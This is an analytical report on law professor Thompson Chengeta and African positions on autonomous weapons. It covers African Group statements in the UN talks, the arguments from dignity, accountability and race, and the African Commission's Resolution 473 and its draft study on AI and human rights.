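# Thompson Chengeta and African Regional Positions on Autonomous Weapons

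## Who Thompson Chengeta is and how African states entered the debate

Thompson Chengeta is a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University who studies autonomous weapons and campaigns for a treaty against them. For more than a decade he has tried to draw African governments and institutions into the international talks. African bodies have meanwhile produced several texts: group statements at the UN, a human rights resolution, a communiqué from West Africa and an unfinished common position at the African Union. The texts differ a good deal in who adopted them and whom they bind. Chengeta's part in them ranges from documented leadership to no recorded role.

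### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns (2017), the South African jurist who supervised Chengeta's doctorate, contrasted such weapons with armed drones, whose operator may be half a world away but still fires the weapon. An autonomous weapon's on-board computers determine whom to strike and when. Lawyers call these steps the "critical functions".

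The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, a torpedo that used microphones to home in on the sound of a submarine. American forces first used it against German U-boats in 1943. Chengeta and Manyatera define autonomous weapon systems more narrowly, as robotic weapons powered by AI, which would exclude Fido. But Chengeta's concerns are broader than those of most arms control diplomats, because he worries about police and border forces as well as armies.

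Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand and control a use of force well enough to decide on it and answer for it. Human Rights Watch (2018) gave the legal reasons for it in a statement to UN talks on 11 April of that year. No programmer can prepare a machine for every situation it may meet. Whether force is necessary and proportionate depends on the case, and someone has to judge each one. A court could also hardly convict a commander for a robot's actions that nobody could have foreseen.

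How much human control is enough remains unsettled, which lets a state endorse human control without endorsing a treaty. Campaigners hold that requiring human control is equivalent to banning fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) said so on 9 April, provided that the control is "truly meaningful". Many governments accept the requirement but not the ban. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, an account of the April talks for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that virtually every state that spoke wanted to keep human control over the use of force. About two dozen of them, mostly European, saw no need for new law at that time.

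### Geneva and New York

The subject came to the UN as a human rights question. In 2013 Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the Human Rights Council with a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. In a 2018 conference paper published by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP (2018), the UN's former High Representative for Disarmament Affairs recalled meeting Heyns soon after the report came out and pressing governments to move the matter from the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, to its First Committee, which handles disarmament. By this account, sixteen countries in the First Committee then backed taking it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

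The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, and its member states meet in Geneva. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that they agreed a first mandate on autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts has since continued the work. It is open to any interested state, so African states can take part without being parties to the treaty. Ghana took part in April 2018 without having signed the treaty, and Egypt had signed but not ratified it.

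CCW states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. At the review conference of November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that governments now have two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional.

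The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, so no single state can block a text there. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row, with 163 states in support according to Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called. Such resolutions don't bind states, but they can show how isolated the objectors are. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, which objectors are free to skip.

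### Who speaks for Africa

Several bodies do, and their words carry different legal weight.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights promotes and interprets the African Charter, a treaty that binds nearly every state on the continent. Its eleven members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Their resolutions and general comments are authoritative interpretations of the Charter but are not themselves binding. In 2015 the Commission adopted General Comment No. 3, on the right to life. One sentence, quoted in a later resolution on AfricanLII, states that the autonomy of machines that select human targets or use force "should be subject to meaningful human control".

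The African Union is the organisation of the continent's states. Its fifteen-member Peace and Security Council decides on conflict and security matters, and under the Council's founding protocol all the Union's member states agree to accept and implement its decisions. The Council also issues press statements, which are not decisions of this kind. An African Union organ can also adopt a Common African Position, which is a policy text for member states to use in global negotiations, not a treaty. Members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) have made binding law on weapons before, in their 2006 convention on small arms, but a conference communiqué is not binding.

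The African Group is a looser arrangement through which African states coordinate at the UN, with a diplomat from one state reading out a text on behalf of all. For instance, the African Group (2022) statement on conventional weapons in the First Committee came from the Group's coordinator in New York and was headed "adopted version". The Group's statements can also draw on the language of other bodies. A draft statement on explosive weapons in towns and cities (Group of African States, 2020) quoted a press statement that the Peace and Security Council had issued the year before. Group statements are political signals that create no legal obligations, and they don't establish how far each member supports them.

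### Chengeta's career

Chengeta studied law at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, the University of Pretoria and Harvard. His master's theses were on targeted killing by drone and human control of military AI. His Pretoria doctorate was on international law and autonomous weapons, and Heyns supervised it, according to the university's introduction to Chengeta's *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots*.

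He also worked for Heyns's UN mandate. According to ICRAC's profile, *Thompson Chengeta*, he took part in the research and drafting of the 2013 report, and HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, lists him among the experts who did this work. Such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects, and the report was published under Heyns's name, so it is safest to call Chengeta a contributor.

Chengeta was a fellow at the University of Johannesburg in 2018. He later held a European Research Council fellowship at Southampton, according to E-International Relations' *Author profile*. Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights reports that Liverpool John Moores appointed him professor in 2024.

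The UN Secretary-General appointed Chengeta to the fifteen-member Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. HCSS and the Centre for Human Rights both list the appointment, but their profiles are undated, so it is unclear whether he still sits on the board in late 2026. He also served on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes as a group of researchers with funding from the German foreign ministry. That role has probably ended, since HCSS lists it in the past tense, though the Centre for Human Rights still uses the present tense. He is also principal investigator of the African Commission's study on AI and related technologies.

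His campaigning role is Africa lead for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty. He already held the role around 2018, and the Centre for Human Rights still listed it after he moved to Liverpool. His work as a legal expert for ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is also at least partly campaigning, since ICRAC helped to found Stop Killer Robots and argues for a ban in Geneva. None of these is a government post. Chengeta speaks at the UN as a scholar or a campaigner, not for the African Group, which is represented by its own diplomats.

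### The 2018 seminar and the African Group's statement

On 27 March 2018 the African Union held a high-level seminar on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for diplomats from its missions there. Chengeta coordinated it with Sabine Böhlke-Möller, Namibia's ambassador. His research chair at Johannesburg organised the event with the African Union and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to prepare for the expert group's session in April. These details come from the international law institute at Pretoria that Heyns directed (ICLA, 2018). Wareham, writing for the campaign, says the purpose was closer regional collaboration. Neither account mentions an agreed text, so the seminar seems to have been a briefing rather than a negotiation. It is still the clearest documented case of Chengeta bringing African governments into the debate.

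Thirteen days later, on 9 April, South Africa addressed the expert group on behalf of the African Group (United Nations, 2018). The Group found it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" for people to give up control to machines that would then decide who lives and who dies. ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction* contains the longest published extracts from the statement, and Wareham quotes some of the same phrases.

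It also said that human control should be defined by legal principles, particularly those of treaties and of customary law that binds every state. It said governments should take seriously the Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of war under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. It argued that weapons outside human control "should be banned" before they exist, and that until they are, states should observe a moratorium on developing and manufacturing them, without hindering peaceful uses of the technology. Finally, it called for a legally binding instrument "at the earliest".

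The Group also cited General Comment No. 3, saying that African states had agreed in it that machine autonomy should be subject to meaningful human control. This was an overstatement, because the African Commission's independent members, rather than states, had adopted the comment. The Group arguably endorsed the sentence politically by quoting it, but that does not make the comment an undertaking by governments.

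Few African states had individually backed the ban that the Group called for jointly. Ten of the 84 states at the April session were African, according to Wareham's list of participants. By the end of that week, the campaign listed 26 countries in favour of a ban, six of them African: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe. South Africa was not among them, although it had just read out the Group's call for a ban. The campaign did not count a group statement as each member's position, and invited governments to confirm their support individually.

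Chengeta may have contributed to the text. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists him as speaking for ICRAC later the same day. His statement, which ICRAC (2018) published, resembles the African Group's in several places. He and the Group each made four points, invoked the Martens Clause, warned of a gap in accountability and sought to protect civilian uses of the technology. The closest match is on terminology. Chengeta told the meeting that it "does not matter what name or term is used" for human control so long as the control meets the proper standards, and ADR Daily reports the Group's view in almost the same words.

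That is suggestive, especially so soon after the seminar. But the campaign's members shared briefing papers and stock arguments, and a diplomat who had attended the seminar could have picked up the phrase there. Chengeta probably influenced the statement, but no published source credits him with drafting it, and he did not claim to have done so. A week later, in the Mail & Guardian article *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots* (2018), he praised the statement as South Africa's work on behalf of the Group, called it "very promising", and urged South Africa to pass its own national ban.

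The Group spoke again on 29 August 2018, through Benin, in the debate on possible policy options.

### The 2021 statement

By the end of 2021 the expert group's mandate was running out, and a review conference of the CCW had to decide what came next. In March of that year a UN panel had also told the Security Council that an autonomous drone had been used on the continent, in Libya, as CounterVortex's *UN chief calls for action against autonomous weapons* notes. Nigeria delivered the African Group's statement on 14 December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.

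The Group is credited with calling on that occasion for a new treaty of prohibitions and regulations, which would ban some autonomous weapons and set rules for the rest. This would be a shift from 2018, when it spoke of a ban, a moratorium and a binding instrument. The speakers' list shows that the Group spoke, but the wording remains unconfirmed. The formula comes from a working paper for the April 2018 talks, in which the Non-Aligned Movement, a larger bloc that includes most African states, asked for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations". The African Group has often aligned itself with the Movement in disarmament debates, so the attribution is plausible in substance. No record connects Chengeta with the Group's statement.

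Some African states also joined statements outside the Group that week. Nigeria and Sierra Leone belonged to a cross-regional group of thirteen that made its own statements, and South Africa joined fifteen mostly European and Latin American states in a closing statement. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 68 states had by then called for a legal instrument, but the conference could not agree to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. The expert group got ten more days of meetings in 2022.

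African diplomats continued to work on the issue, and the African Group held a meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in October 2025. When the expert group met in March 2026, over 40 states began the week in favour of negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft text. By the end of the week more than 70 were in favour, and the new supporters included a group of African states, according to WILPF, the women's peace league that runs Reaching Critical Will.

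## Chengeta's case for a common African position

Over about a decade, Chengeta has given African governments several reasons to oppose autonomous weapons, concerning dignity, accountability, race, the danger to African civilians and the choice of forum. None of these is by itself a reason for African states to negotiate as a bloc. That conclusion needs further steps, some of which have to be reconstructed.

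### Dignity and ubuntu

The most philosophical argument is in Chengeta's *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016). It starts from ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea that a person is a person through relations with others. Chengeta traces ubuntu as a political philosophy to Zimbabwe's independence struggle, when people often reserved the word for black Africans. By 1980 the Zimbabwean author Samkange was applying it to everyone, arguing that to be human is to recognise the humanity of others. A South African court later interpreted it to mean that society places equal value on every person.

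Chengeta's next premise is that ubuntu is the same as humanity, which international law already recognises. The Martens Clause refers to it, and the International Court of Justice relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" when it ruled against the United States over Nicaragua. An African diplomat who invokes ubuntu is therefore not asking anyone to accept a foreign idea.

On this account, humanity requires respect for human dignity, which means never treating a person merely as a means. Chengeta's main legal example is a 2006 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. The state would have been treating the passengers as objects by using their deaths to save other people.

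Chengeta's last premises concern the decision to kill. He holds that force respects a person's dignity only if a human deliberates before using it. This matters even if the human decides wrongly, because someone who knows right from wrong has at least acknowledged the victim as a person. A machine can't do this because it has no moral awareness. It follows that an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control violates the dignity even of a lawful target, however accurate it is. Heyns reached the same conclusion in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), and accepted that it would hold even if such weapons could save many lives.

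Chengeta puts the most effort into answering the objection that humanity and dignity are too vague to use. He replies that liberty and equality are also vague, yet judges apply them with the help of rules of interpretation. This is a fair answer for courts, but it is less useful in the Geneva talks, where there is no judge and each government can interpret dignity as it likes.

A harder objection, which even supporters of a ban can accept, is that the dignity argument applies equally to other weapons. An artillery shell kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If killing without deliberating about the victim violates dignity, then so does much of ordinary warfare. The German ruling does not help the argument much, because it protected innocent passengers, and the same court accepted that the state could shoot down a plane with only the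 attackers on board.

Chengeta's premises support a reply, though he does not put it this way. Someone who fires a shell decides on that attack, at that place and time, but nobody decides on each attack an autonomous weapon makes. He makes a similar point in answering the roboticist Ron Arkin, who pointed out that some naval guns already work with very little supervision and asked at what level the human is in the loop. Chengeta distinguishes being able to supervise a machine from making its decisions.

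The reply is convincing for a weapon that roams for days over a wide area, but less so for one that a commander sends to a small area for ten minutes, knowing what is there. Dignity is a good reason to require human control, but it does little to establish how much control is needed, so African states would be unwise to rest their whole case on it.

### Accountability

Chengeta devoted a separate article, *Accountability gap* (2016), to the ways international law can hold someone responsible. He also links accountability to humanity in the dignity article, where he argues that humanity requires the perpetrator of a crime to face prosecution and the victim to receive a remedy. Autonomous weapons may create a "vacuum" in which a crime has occurred but nobody is answerable for it. This is because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander may have had neither, though the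 dignity article does not give this reason.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects the claim that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap by comparing machines with people. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, summarises the view that machines should target more accurately because they are free of human biases and negative emotions. On this view the gap is also nothing new, since a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake usually commits no war crime either. *Accountability*, a chapter in a Cambridge book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, also denies that autonomy would create such a gap, because a state remains responsible for what its forces do, whether or not anyone goes to prison.

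The comparison with human error omits a difference in how mistakes can be investigated. Investigators can ask what a soldier saw and believed, and sometimes they find that the mistake was not honest. When a machine makes the mistake, they have software records and a long chain of people who each did a small part of the work. State responsibility may also be of little use to an African family with a claim against a powerful country that accepts no court's jurisdiction.

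The gap exists, but it is probably narrower than Chengeta suggests. A treaty could narrow it further by requiring states to name a commander responsible for every use of the weapons. That would regulate their use, which falls short of the ban he wants.

### Race and biased targeting

By 2022 Chengeta was connecting accountability with race. His LJMU staff page lists a chapter from that year called "Accountability Gap and Racial Oppression". He and Gift Manyatera of Midlands State University make the racial argument at length in an article published in the *Midlands State University Law Review* in May 2026. They call the Geneva talks of December 2021 "recent", so the article is best read as a text of that time.

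They start from the view that weapons technology is not neutral, because it reflects the politics of those who build it. They expect states to use autonomous weapons much as they have used armed drones, in counter-terrorism operations abroad, where UN reports have found that civilians in Muslim communities suffer disproportionately. Human rights law has detailed rules against racial discrimination but the law of war does not, so anyone who judges the weapons by the law of war alone will overlook the problem. They also warn that foreign companies are collecting images of African faces to train recognition systems, and that others may later use this data in weapons against the people it came from.

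One can object that bias in a recognition system is a technical fault, which engineers can measure and reduce more easily than a frightened soldier's prejudices. On this view, bias is a reason for strict testing rather than a ban. Chengeta and Manyatera also overstate the point when they write that autonomous weapons "heavily rely" on facial recognition, since many target radars or vehicles.

Their article contains material for two replies. The first is that the obvious way to fix a system that recognises African faces badly is to collect more images of African faces, which is the practice they object to. The second is that a weapon that recognises everyone equally well can still be used mostly against the same people. The second reply is better, but it applies equally to drones with human pilots. Its specific objection to autonomous weapons is the fear that they will make such operations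 cheaper and more frequent.

### African civilians and South African leadership

Chengeta wrote most directly about the danger to ordinary people in the Mail & Guardian in April 2018. He said that governments had "no time or money to waste" and that, although the technology was complex, they faced a simple question of whether machines should make life-and-death decisions. According to the University of Pretoria's summary, he wanted South Africa to adopt a national ban, join the African countries that already backed an international one, and persuade others to follow. In the dignity article, he had warned that autonomous weapons and the rules on them end up affecting African countries that had no part in making either.

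According to Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, South Africa's support would carry weight because it has the continent's most advanced aerospace and defence industry. Because of that industry, South Africa also has something to lose from a ban.

Oyewole and his three co-authors, all political scientists, complain that African writing on autonomous weapons, Chengeta's included, has dealt with the risks and ignored the benefits. Several African armies have lost thousands of soldiers to insurgents in recent years, and some 20 countries have 10,000 or fewer active personnel. Machines could gather intelligence, clear mines, evacuate the wounded and strike without risking troops. They might also spare civilians, who made up nine per cent of those killed in targeted strikes in a study of 514 air strikes in Nigeria. A country's neighbours may also acquire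 such weapons even if it abstains.

The article also describes risks. African states could become dependent on foreign suppliers, and their wars could become testing grounds for foreign weapons. Armed groups could capture the weapons, and governments could use them against their own people, on a continent where half the population lives in countries that Freedom House rates as not free. Oyewole and colleagues conclude that governments should weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, but they don't make that comparison themselves.

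Their evidence that the weapons have already arrived shows a growing market for drones, but not that African armies are buying weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They count 167 drones with "varying degrees of autonomy", worth about $404 million, that 19 African countries and the African Union bought between 2000 and 2024, almost half of them from Turkey. The features listed are mostly automatic take-off, landing and navigation, and some entries describe aircraft that are primarily remotely piloted. One model, which Chad bought, has automatic target recognition, but this may only help an operator to choose targets.

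The best candidate for such a weapon is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that forces of Libya's Government of National Accord used in 2020. A UN panel reported that it had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, which would mean that an African government had used such a weapon. The manufacturer denied the panel's account, as Chengeta and Manyatera acknowledge, and said that a human should stay involved.

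Chengeta cites an accident at Lohatla in South Africa, as do Oyewole and colleagues. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the army's Battle School, a computerised twin 35 mm cannon began firing uncontrollably, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. Chengeta calls the weapon a "robot cannon" that mysteriously fired on its own. Oyewole and colleagues present the accident as a warning about automated "and possibly autonomous" weapons, and leave open whether the fault was in the software or the mechanics.

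The Lohatla gun malfunctioned and kept firing. An autonomous weapon in the relevant sense selects its targets, and neither account suggests that the gun was selecting targets when it killed the soldiers. Under the distinction Oyewole and colleagues draw, it belongs with automated weapons, which repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Lohatla is good evidence that a computerised gun can kill the people around it, but it doesn't show whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian.

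Chengeta could answer the case for benefits by arguing that dignity is an absolute right, so no benefit can outweigh its violation, but that will persuade only people who already accept his premises. A more practical answer is that few of the claimed benefits require autonomous weapons. Surveillance, mine clearance and medical evacuation don't require a machine to choose whom to attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect them. Remotely piloted drones already let an army strike without risking its soldiers. Autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to work when the enemy jams communications.

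The two sides may also be closer than the 2025 article suggests. *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Olumba, Oyewole and the same two co-authors, proposes regulation based on ubuntu and collective human accountability.

### The choice of forum

In the title of another 2022 chapter, published in a memorial volume for Heyns, Chengeta asks whether the CCW is the appropriate framework for a new law on autonomous weapons. He and Manyatera argue in their article that it may not be. The CCW applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover police and border forces. It also leaves out the law on when states may go to war. During the talks of December 2021, several states objected to any mention of human rights law in the expert group's report because of the CCW's limited scope.

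Under the law of war, a weapon is illegal in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes superfluous injury or does serious damage to the environment. Chengeta and Manyatera would add a fourth ground, a real risk to peace, because a state will find it easier to attack if it can do so without losing soldiers.

This argument draws on the history of who wrote the rules. Twelve European states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864. The article says every African country was under colonial rule when states adopted the modern Geneva Conventions in 1949. That is wrong, since Egypt and Ethiopia both signed, but most of the continent had no seat at the negotiations. The African Charter, by contrast, states that "nothing shall justify the domination of a people by another". The article accepts that the law of war has a role but objects to its being the only measure.

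The main argument for staying in the CCW is that the military powers belong to it, as Canada told the expert group in 2021. A treaty made elsewhere might bind only countries that never meant to build the weapons. Some of Chengeta's allies also wanted to stay, including ICRAC, which in 2021 called it "vital" that the CCW begin negotiations. His doubts gained force in November 2026, when the military powers were present and Russia used its position to keep out the word "negotiate".

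The proposed new ground for illegality is harder to defend. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones also make it easier to attack without losses, so the test would apply to many weapons that states, including African ones, do not intend to give up.

### From these arguments to a joint position

The dignity article asks African states to participate more fully in the debate and to share their experience of ubuntu. The newspaper article asks South Africa to recruit other countries to support a ban. Neither asks for a single African text, so the case for one has to be reconstructed from shared exposure to the weapons, distinct African norms and the weakness of small delegations.

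Chengeta says that African countries will feel the effects of weapons they did not make. The inference that they therefore share an interest is a reconstruction of his argument. Libya appears to be a counterexample, since a government fighting insurgents may want a weapon that its neighbours fear.

Chengeta and Manyatera maintain that Africans share some values, such as ubuntu and freedom from domination, despite the continent's diversity. But Chengeta had earlier equated ubuntu with humanity, which every delegation claims to respect. At a colloquium in Bruges in 2020, a scholar asked one of the two which African values the law of war left out. They answer in the article that the values largely overlap, and that the real dispute is over which body of law applies and who decided that. This is more convincing as a complaint about history and procedure than as proof of a separate African ethic.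 It still gives African states a definite demand to make together, that human rights law should count.

Chengeta observed in 2016 that few African states took part in most UN meetings on autonomous weapons. Ishmael Bhila, a doctoral researcher at Portsmouth whose organisation belongs to Stop Killer Robots, said in a 2023 interview with RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law, that only 17 of Africa's 54 states had contributed to the expert group since 2017. He said Zimbabwe's mission in Geneva had 12 people to follow around 560 UN treaties. Some African states could send only interns, and some had nobody in the room. The report under discussion was available only in English, although Bhila counted 29 African states as francophone.

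Late sittings made this worse, because a large delegation can change its team in the evening and a small one can't. Bhila believes that military powers prolonged meetings on purpose, though this is hard to prove. The effect of the late sittings is easier to see in the 2023 report. Latin American and Caribbean states had tried to get race into it, but the first draft mentioned ethnicity and gender and not race, and the final draft, finished long after working hours, dropped the whole subject.

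A common position would be only a partial remedy, and Bhila did not propose it as one. An agreed text would give a lone diplomat the instructions that a busy ministry has no time to write. The African Union could issue it in French, Arabic and Portuguese as well as English. Delegations could take turns at the late sittings, with one speaking for all. But delegates would still need translations of the CCW's own drafts, and a text agreed months earlier could not settle new wording that somebody proposes late at night. To negotiate such wording, African governments would have to let a few well-briefed diplomats act for the rest, which they may not want to do.

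African states would also have to agree among themselves. Bhila named South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt as the countries that might want to develop or use autonomous weapons. A text that suits all three could be weaker than what Ghana or Uganda would say alone.

The gain from a common position would also depend on the forum. By Bhila's count, only 26 African states had joined or signed the CCW, and a single objector can block a decision there even if all of them agree. In the General Assembly, all 54 African states have a vote, which gives them more than a quarter of the total. Greater agreement among African governments therefore gives them more reason to take the issue there.

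## Resolution 473 and the African Commission's study

On 25 February 2021, the African Commission applied the African Charter to AI in general by adopting Resolution 473, although it has no vote in the General Assembly and does not negotiate in Geneva. The Commission then produced a long study, with Chengeta as consultant.

### The text of the resolution

Most of the African Commission's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (ACHPR, 2021) concerns civilian technology. The commissioners were worried about hate speech, deepfakes, data protection, jobs, and imported systems that don't suit African conditions. The word "weapon" appears once, in the name of the UN expert group.

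The resolution's preamble refers to weapons in two quotations. One is the sentence on meaningful human control from General Comment No. 3 of 2015. The other is from the African Group's 2018 statement in Geneva, and includes the Group's view that dignity and humanity are "the parents of all human rights". The resolution repeats this moral language but does not mention the ban, the moratorium or the legally binding instrument that the Group had called for.

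In most of the resolution's seven numbered paragraphs, the Commission makes general requests. It asks, for instance, that states make automated decisions understandable to the people affected, and that the African Union develop regional rules. In paragraph 6, the most relevant to weapons, the Commission "appeals" to states to keep all new technologies with "far reaching consequences for humans" under meaningful human control. It adds that this "emerging norm" of human control "should be codified as a human rights principle".

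Paragraph 6 covers autonomous weapons because they have far-reaching consequences. It also covers software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and human control can't mean the same thing in all these cases. A bank manager can reverse a wrongly refused loan a week later, but a killing is irreversible, so control over a weapon has to come before it fires. The resolution has no definition that would separate such cases. The Commission also called the norm "emerging", thereby conceding that it was not yet settled law.

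### What the resolution obliges states to do

The resolution places no legal obligations on states beyond those already in the Charter. Article 45 of the Charter lets the Commission carry out studies, give its views, make recommendations to governments and formulate principles on which governments "may base their legislations". These powers do not allow it to create new obligations by resolution, so a state would not breach a treaty merely by ignoring paragraph 6.

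The right to life, by contrast, is in the Charter itself. If an African army's autonomous weapon killed a family at a checkpoint, relatives could complain to the Commission that the killing was arbitrary and therefore violated Article 4. They could cite General Comment No. 3 as the Commission's own reading of that article, with Resolution 473 in support, and the commissioners would find it awkward to depart from either.

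Commissioners can also raise the subject when governments report on how they apply the Charter, but many don't report on time. According to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), only seven countries were up to date with their reports in May 2026. Another 18 had more than three reports overdue, and six had never submitted one.

The resolution has political uses too. Governments can quote it in their own texts, as West African states did at Freetown in 2024.

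Resolution 473's firmest commitment is the Commission's promise, in paragraph 7, to study the subject with an African group of experts and to develop guidelines and norms.

### Chengeta's role

Sources describe Chengeta's role in the study differently. The Centre for Human Rights in Pretoria calls him the principal investigator. Solomon Dersso, a member of the Commission, was its focal point for the study (Dersso, 2024, *Inter-Session Activity Report*). In *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*, Dersso (2025) thanked Chengeta as "the consultant providing technical assistance in the development of the study", working through the Pretoria centre. The two descriptions can both be true, since a consultant may lead the research while the Commission keeps responsibility for the text. But Dersso's description suggests a smaller role, and it comes from the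 institution that commissioned the study.

It is less clear whether Chengeta had anything to do with the resolution. The text names no drafter, and no published source credits him with drafting it. When the Centre for Human Rights welcomed the resolution, it quoted its director, Frans Viljoen, and described its own campaign on technology and rights, but did not mention Chengeta. The preamble gives some grounds for suspecting a connection, because it refers to ubuntu and freedom from domination, both themes of his work, and quotes an African Group statement that he had praised in the press. But the rule against domination comes from the Charter, and anyone who had followed the debate could have suggested the rest. His later work on the study is not evidence that he drafted the resolution.

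### Whether the Commission has adopted the study

The study began with an inception workshop in 2023, followed by an expert meeting in May 2024 and a further revision in Rwanda that September, according to Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*. The Commission then invited comments on the draft until 8 May 2025. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) responded with *Comments and Input*, which included contributions from members of an African digital rights alliance.

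The Commission does not appear to have adopted the study by July 2026. Its communiqués list the documents adopted at each session, and the AI study is not on that list in any of the nine communiqués from March 2025 (ACHPR, *Final Communiqué of the 82nd Ordinary Session*, 2025) through the 88th session (ACHPR, 2026).

This is fairly good evidence, because the Commission lists studies when it adopts them, as it did with one on climate change in May 2026. The commissioners have also continued to work on related subjects, reviewing guidelines on access to data in March 2026, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), and draft guidelines on technology companies in July.

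APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026) reported that another session of the Commission ended in Dakar on 21 October. The Commission could have adopted the study there, but without evidence that it did, the study is best cited as a draft. The 2025 text looks like a draft, since its table of contents still contains word-processor error messages.

Adoption would make the study an official view of the Commission but not make it binding. For now, the study mainly shows what the Commission's experts think, and General Comment No. 3 remains the more authoritative text on weapons.

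### The argument against algorithmic killing

ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) discusses weapons mainly in its chapter on the right to life. The chapter starts from General Comment No. 3, under which a killing is arbitrary if international law, or a more protective national law, does not permit it. Whether a killing is arbitrary also depends on appropriateness, justice, predictability, reasonableness, necessity and proportionality.

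The drafters then use these criteria to question whether it is appropriate to give machines power over life and death, and whether anyone can predict what autonomous weapons will do. They also doubt that the weapons can comply with the rules on the use of force, or that anyone will be held accountable for the deaths they cause.

The drafters' strongest conclusion comes from the law on policing. General Comment No. 3 prohibits intentional killing "unless strictly unavoidable to protect another life or other lives". To apply this rule, a police officer has to judge whether a man is reaching for a gun or a phone, whether he might calm down, and whether anyone else is in danger. The drafters hold that such decisions need human judgement, awareness of the situation and intuition, and conclude that the rule "excludes without exception" any reliance on algorithms to decide on lethal force.

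A robot is better placed than an officer to hold its fire, because it has no life of its own to protect and can wait until the man actually shoots. But this also weakens the case for letting the robot decide, since the wait will often give a human operator time to look at the pictures and make the decision.

The conclusion still goes beyond General Comment No. 3, in which the Commission accepted some machine autonomy as long as people keep meaningful control. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the study, because algorithmic killing cannot be responsible if the Charter rules it out without exception. In that passage, the drafters list military technologies, including autonomous weapons, and ask for regulation to ensure that states use them "responsibly and ethically".

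### From policing to war

The drafters apply their conclusion to lethal force in general, but the argument from policing does not carry over to armed conflict. That argument relies mainly on the rule of last resort, which does not apply in war. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep in a barracks and poses no immediate threat, without first attempting an arrest. Because international law permits this killing, it is hard to call it arbitrary under the General Comment's own definition.

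Proportionality also means different things in policing and in war. Police must weigh the force they use against the danger a suspect poses, while an army must weigh the civilian harm it expects to cause against the military advantage of the attack.

The need for judgement does apply in armed conflict, where someone has to tell fighters from civilians, notice when a person surrenders, and decide whether the likely harm to bystanders is excessive. The drafters make this argument separately and more cautiously, writing that autonomous weapons "may be incapable" of following the law of war. The argument's strength depends on the weapon and the place. It is strong for a village where insurgents dress like everyone else, but weak for a warship on the open sea. For armed conflict, then, the study supports human control and limits on where states may use these weapons, but it does not justify a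 complete ban.

This gap is smaller than it looks, because much state violence is not armed conflict in the legal sense. Dersso points out that human rights standards govern the parties' conduct when fighting stays below that threshold. The argument from policing therefore applies in full to police units, border guards and soldiers sent to stop a riot. The CCW largely leaves out these cases, as Chengeta has complained, so they are where the study is most useful.

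The study also notes that a state's duty to protect life can extend outside its borders, and cites press reports that Israel used AI to identify targets in Gaza. The systems in those reports proposed targets to human officers, so they were not autonomous weapons. The study's term "lethal AI technologies" covers both such systems and autonomous weapons, which makes the danger look more immediate but makes it harder to tell which systems the drafters would prohibit.

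They accept that AI can also protect life, for instance by helping police defuse bombs or rescue hostages, neither of which requires a machine to decide whom to kill.

### How far the study relies on Chengeta

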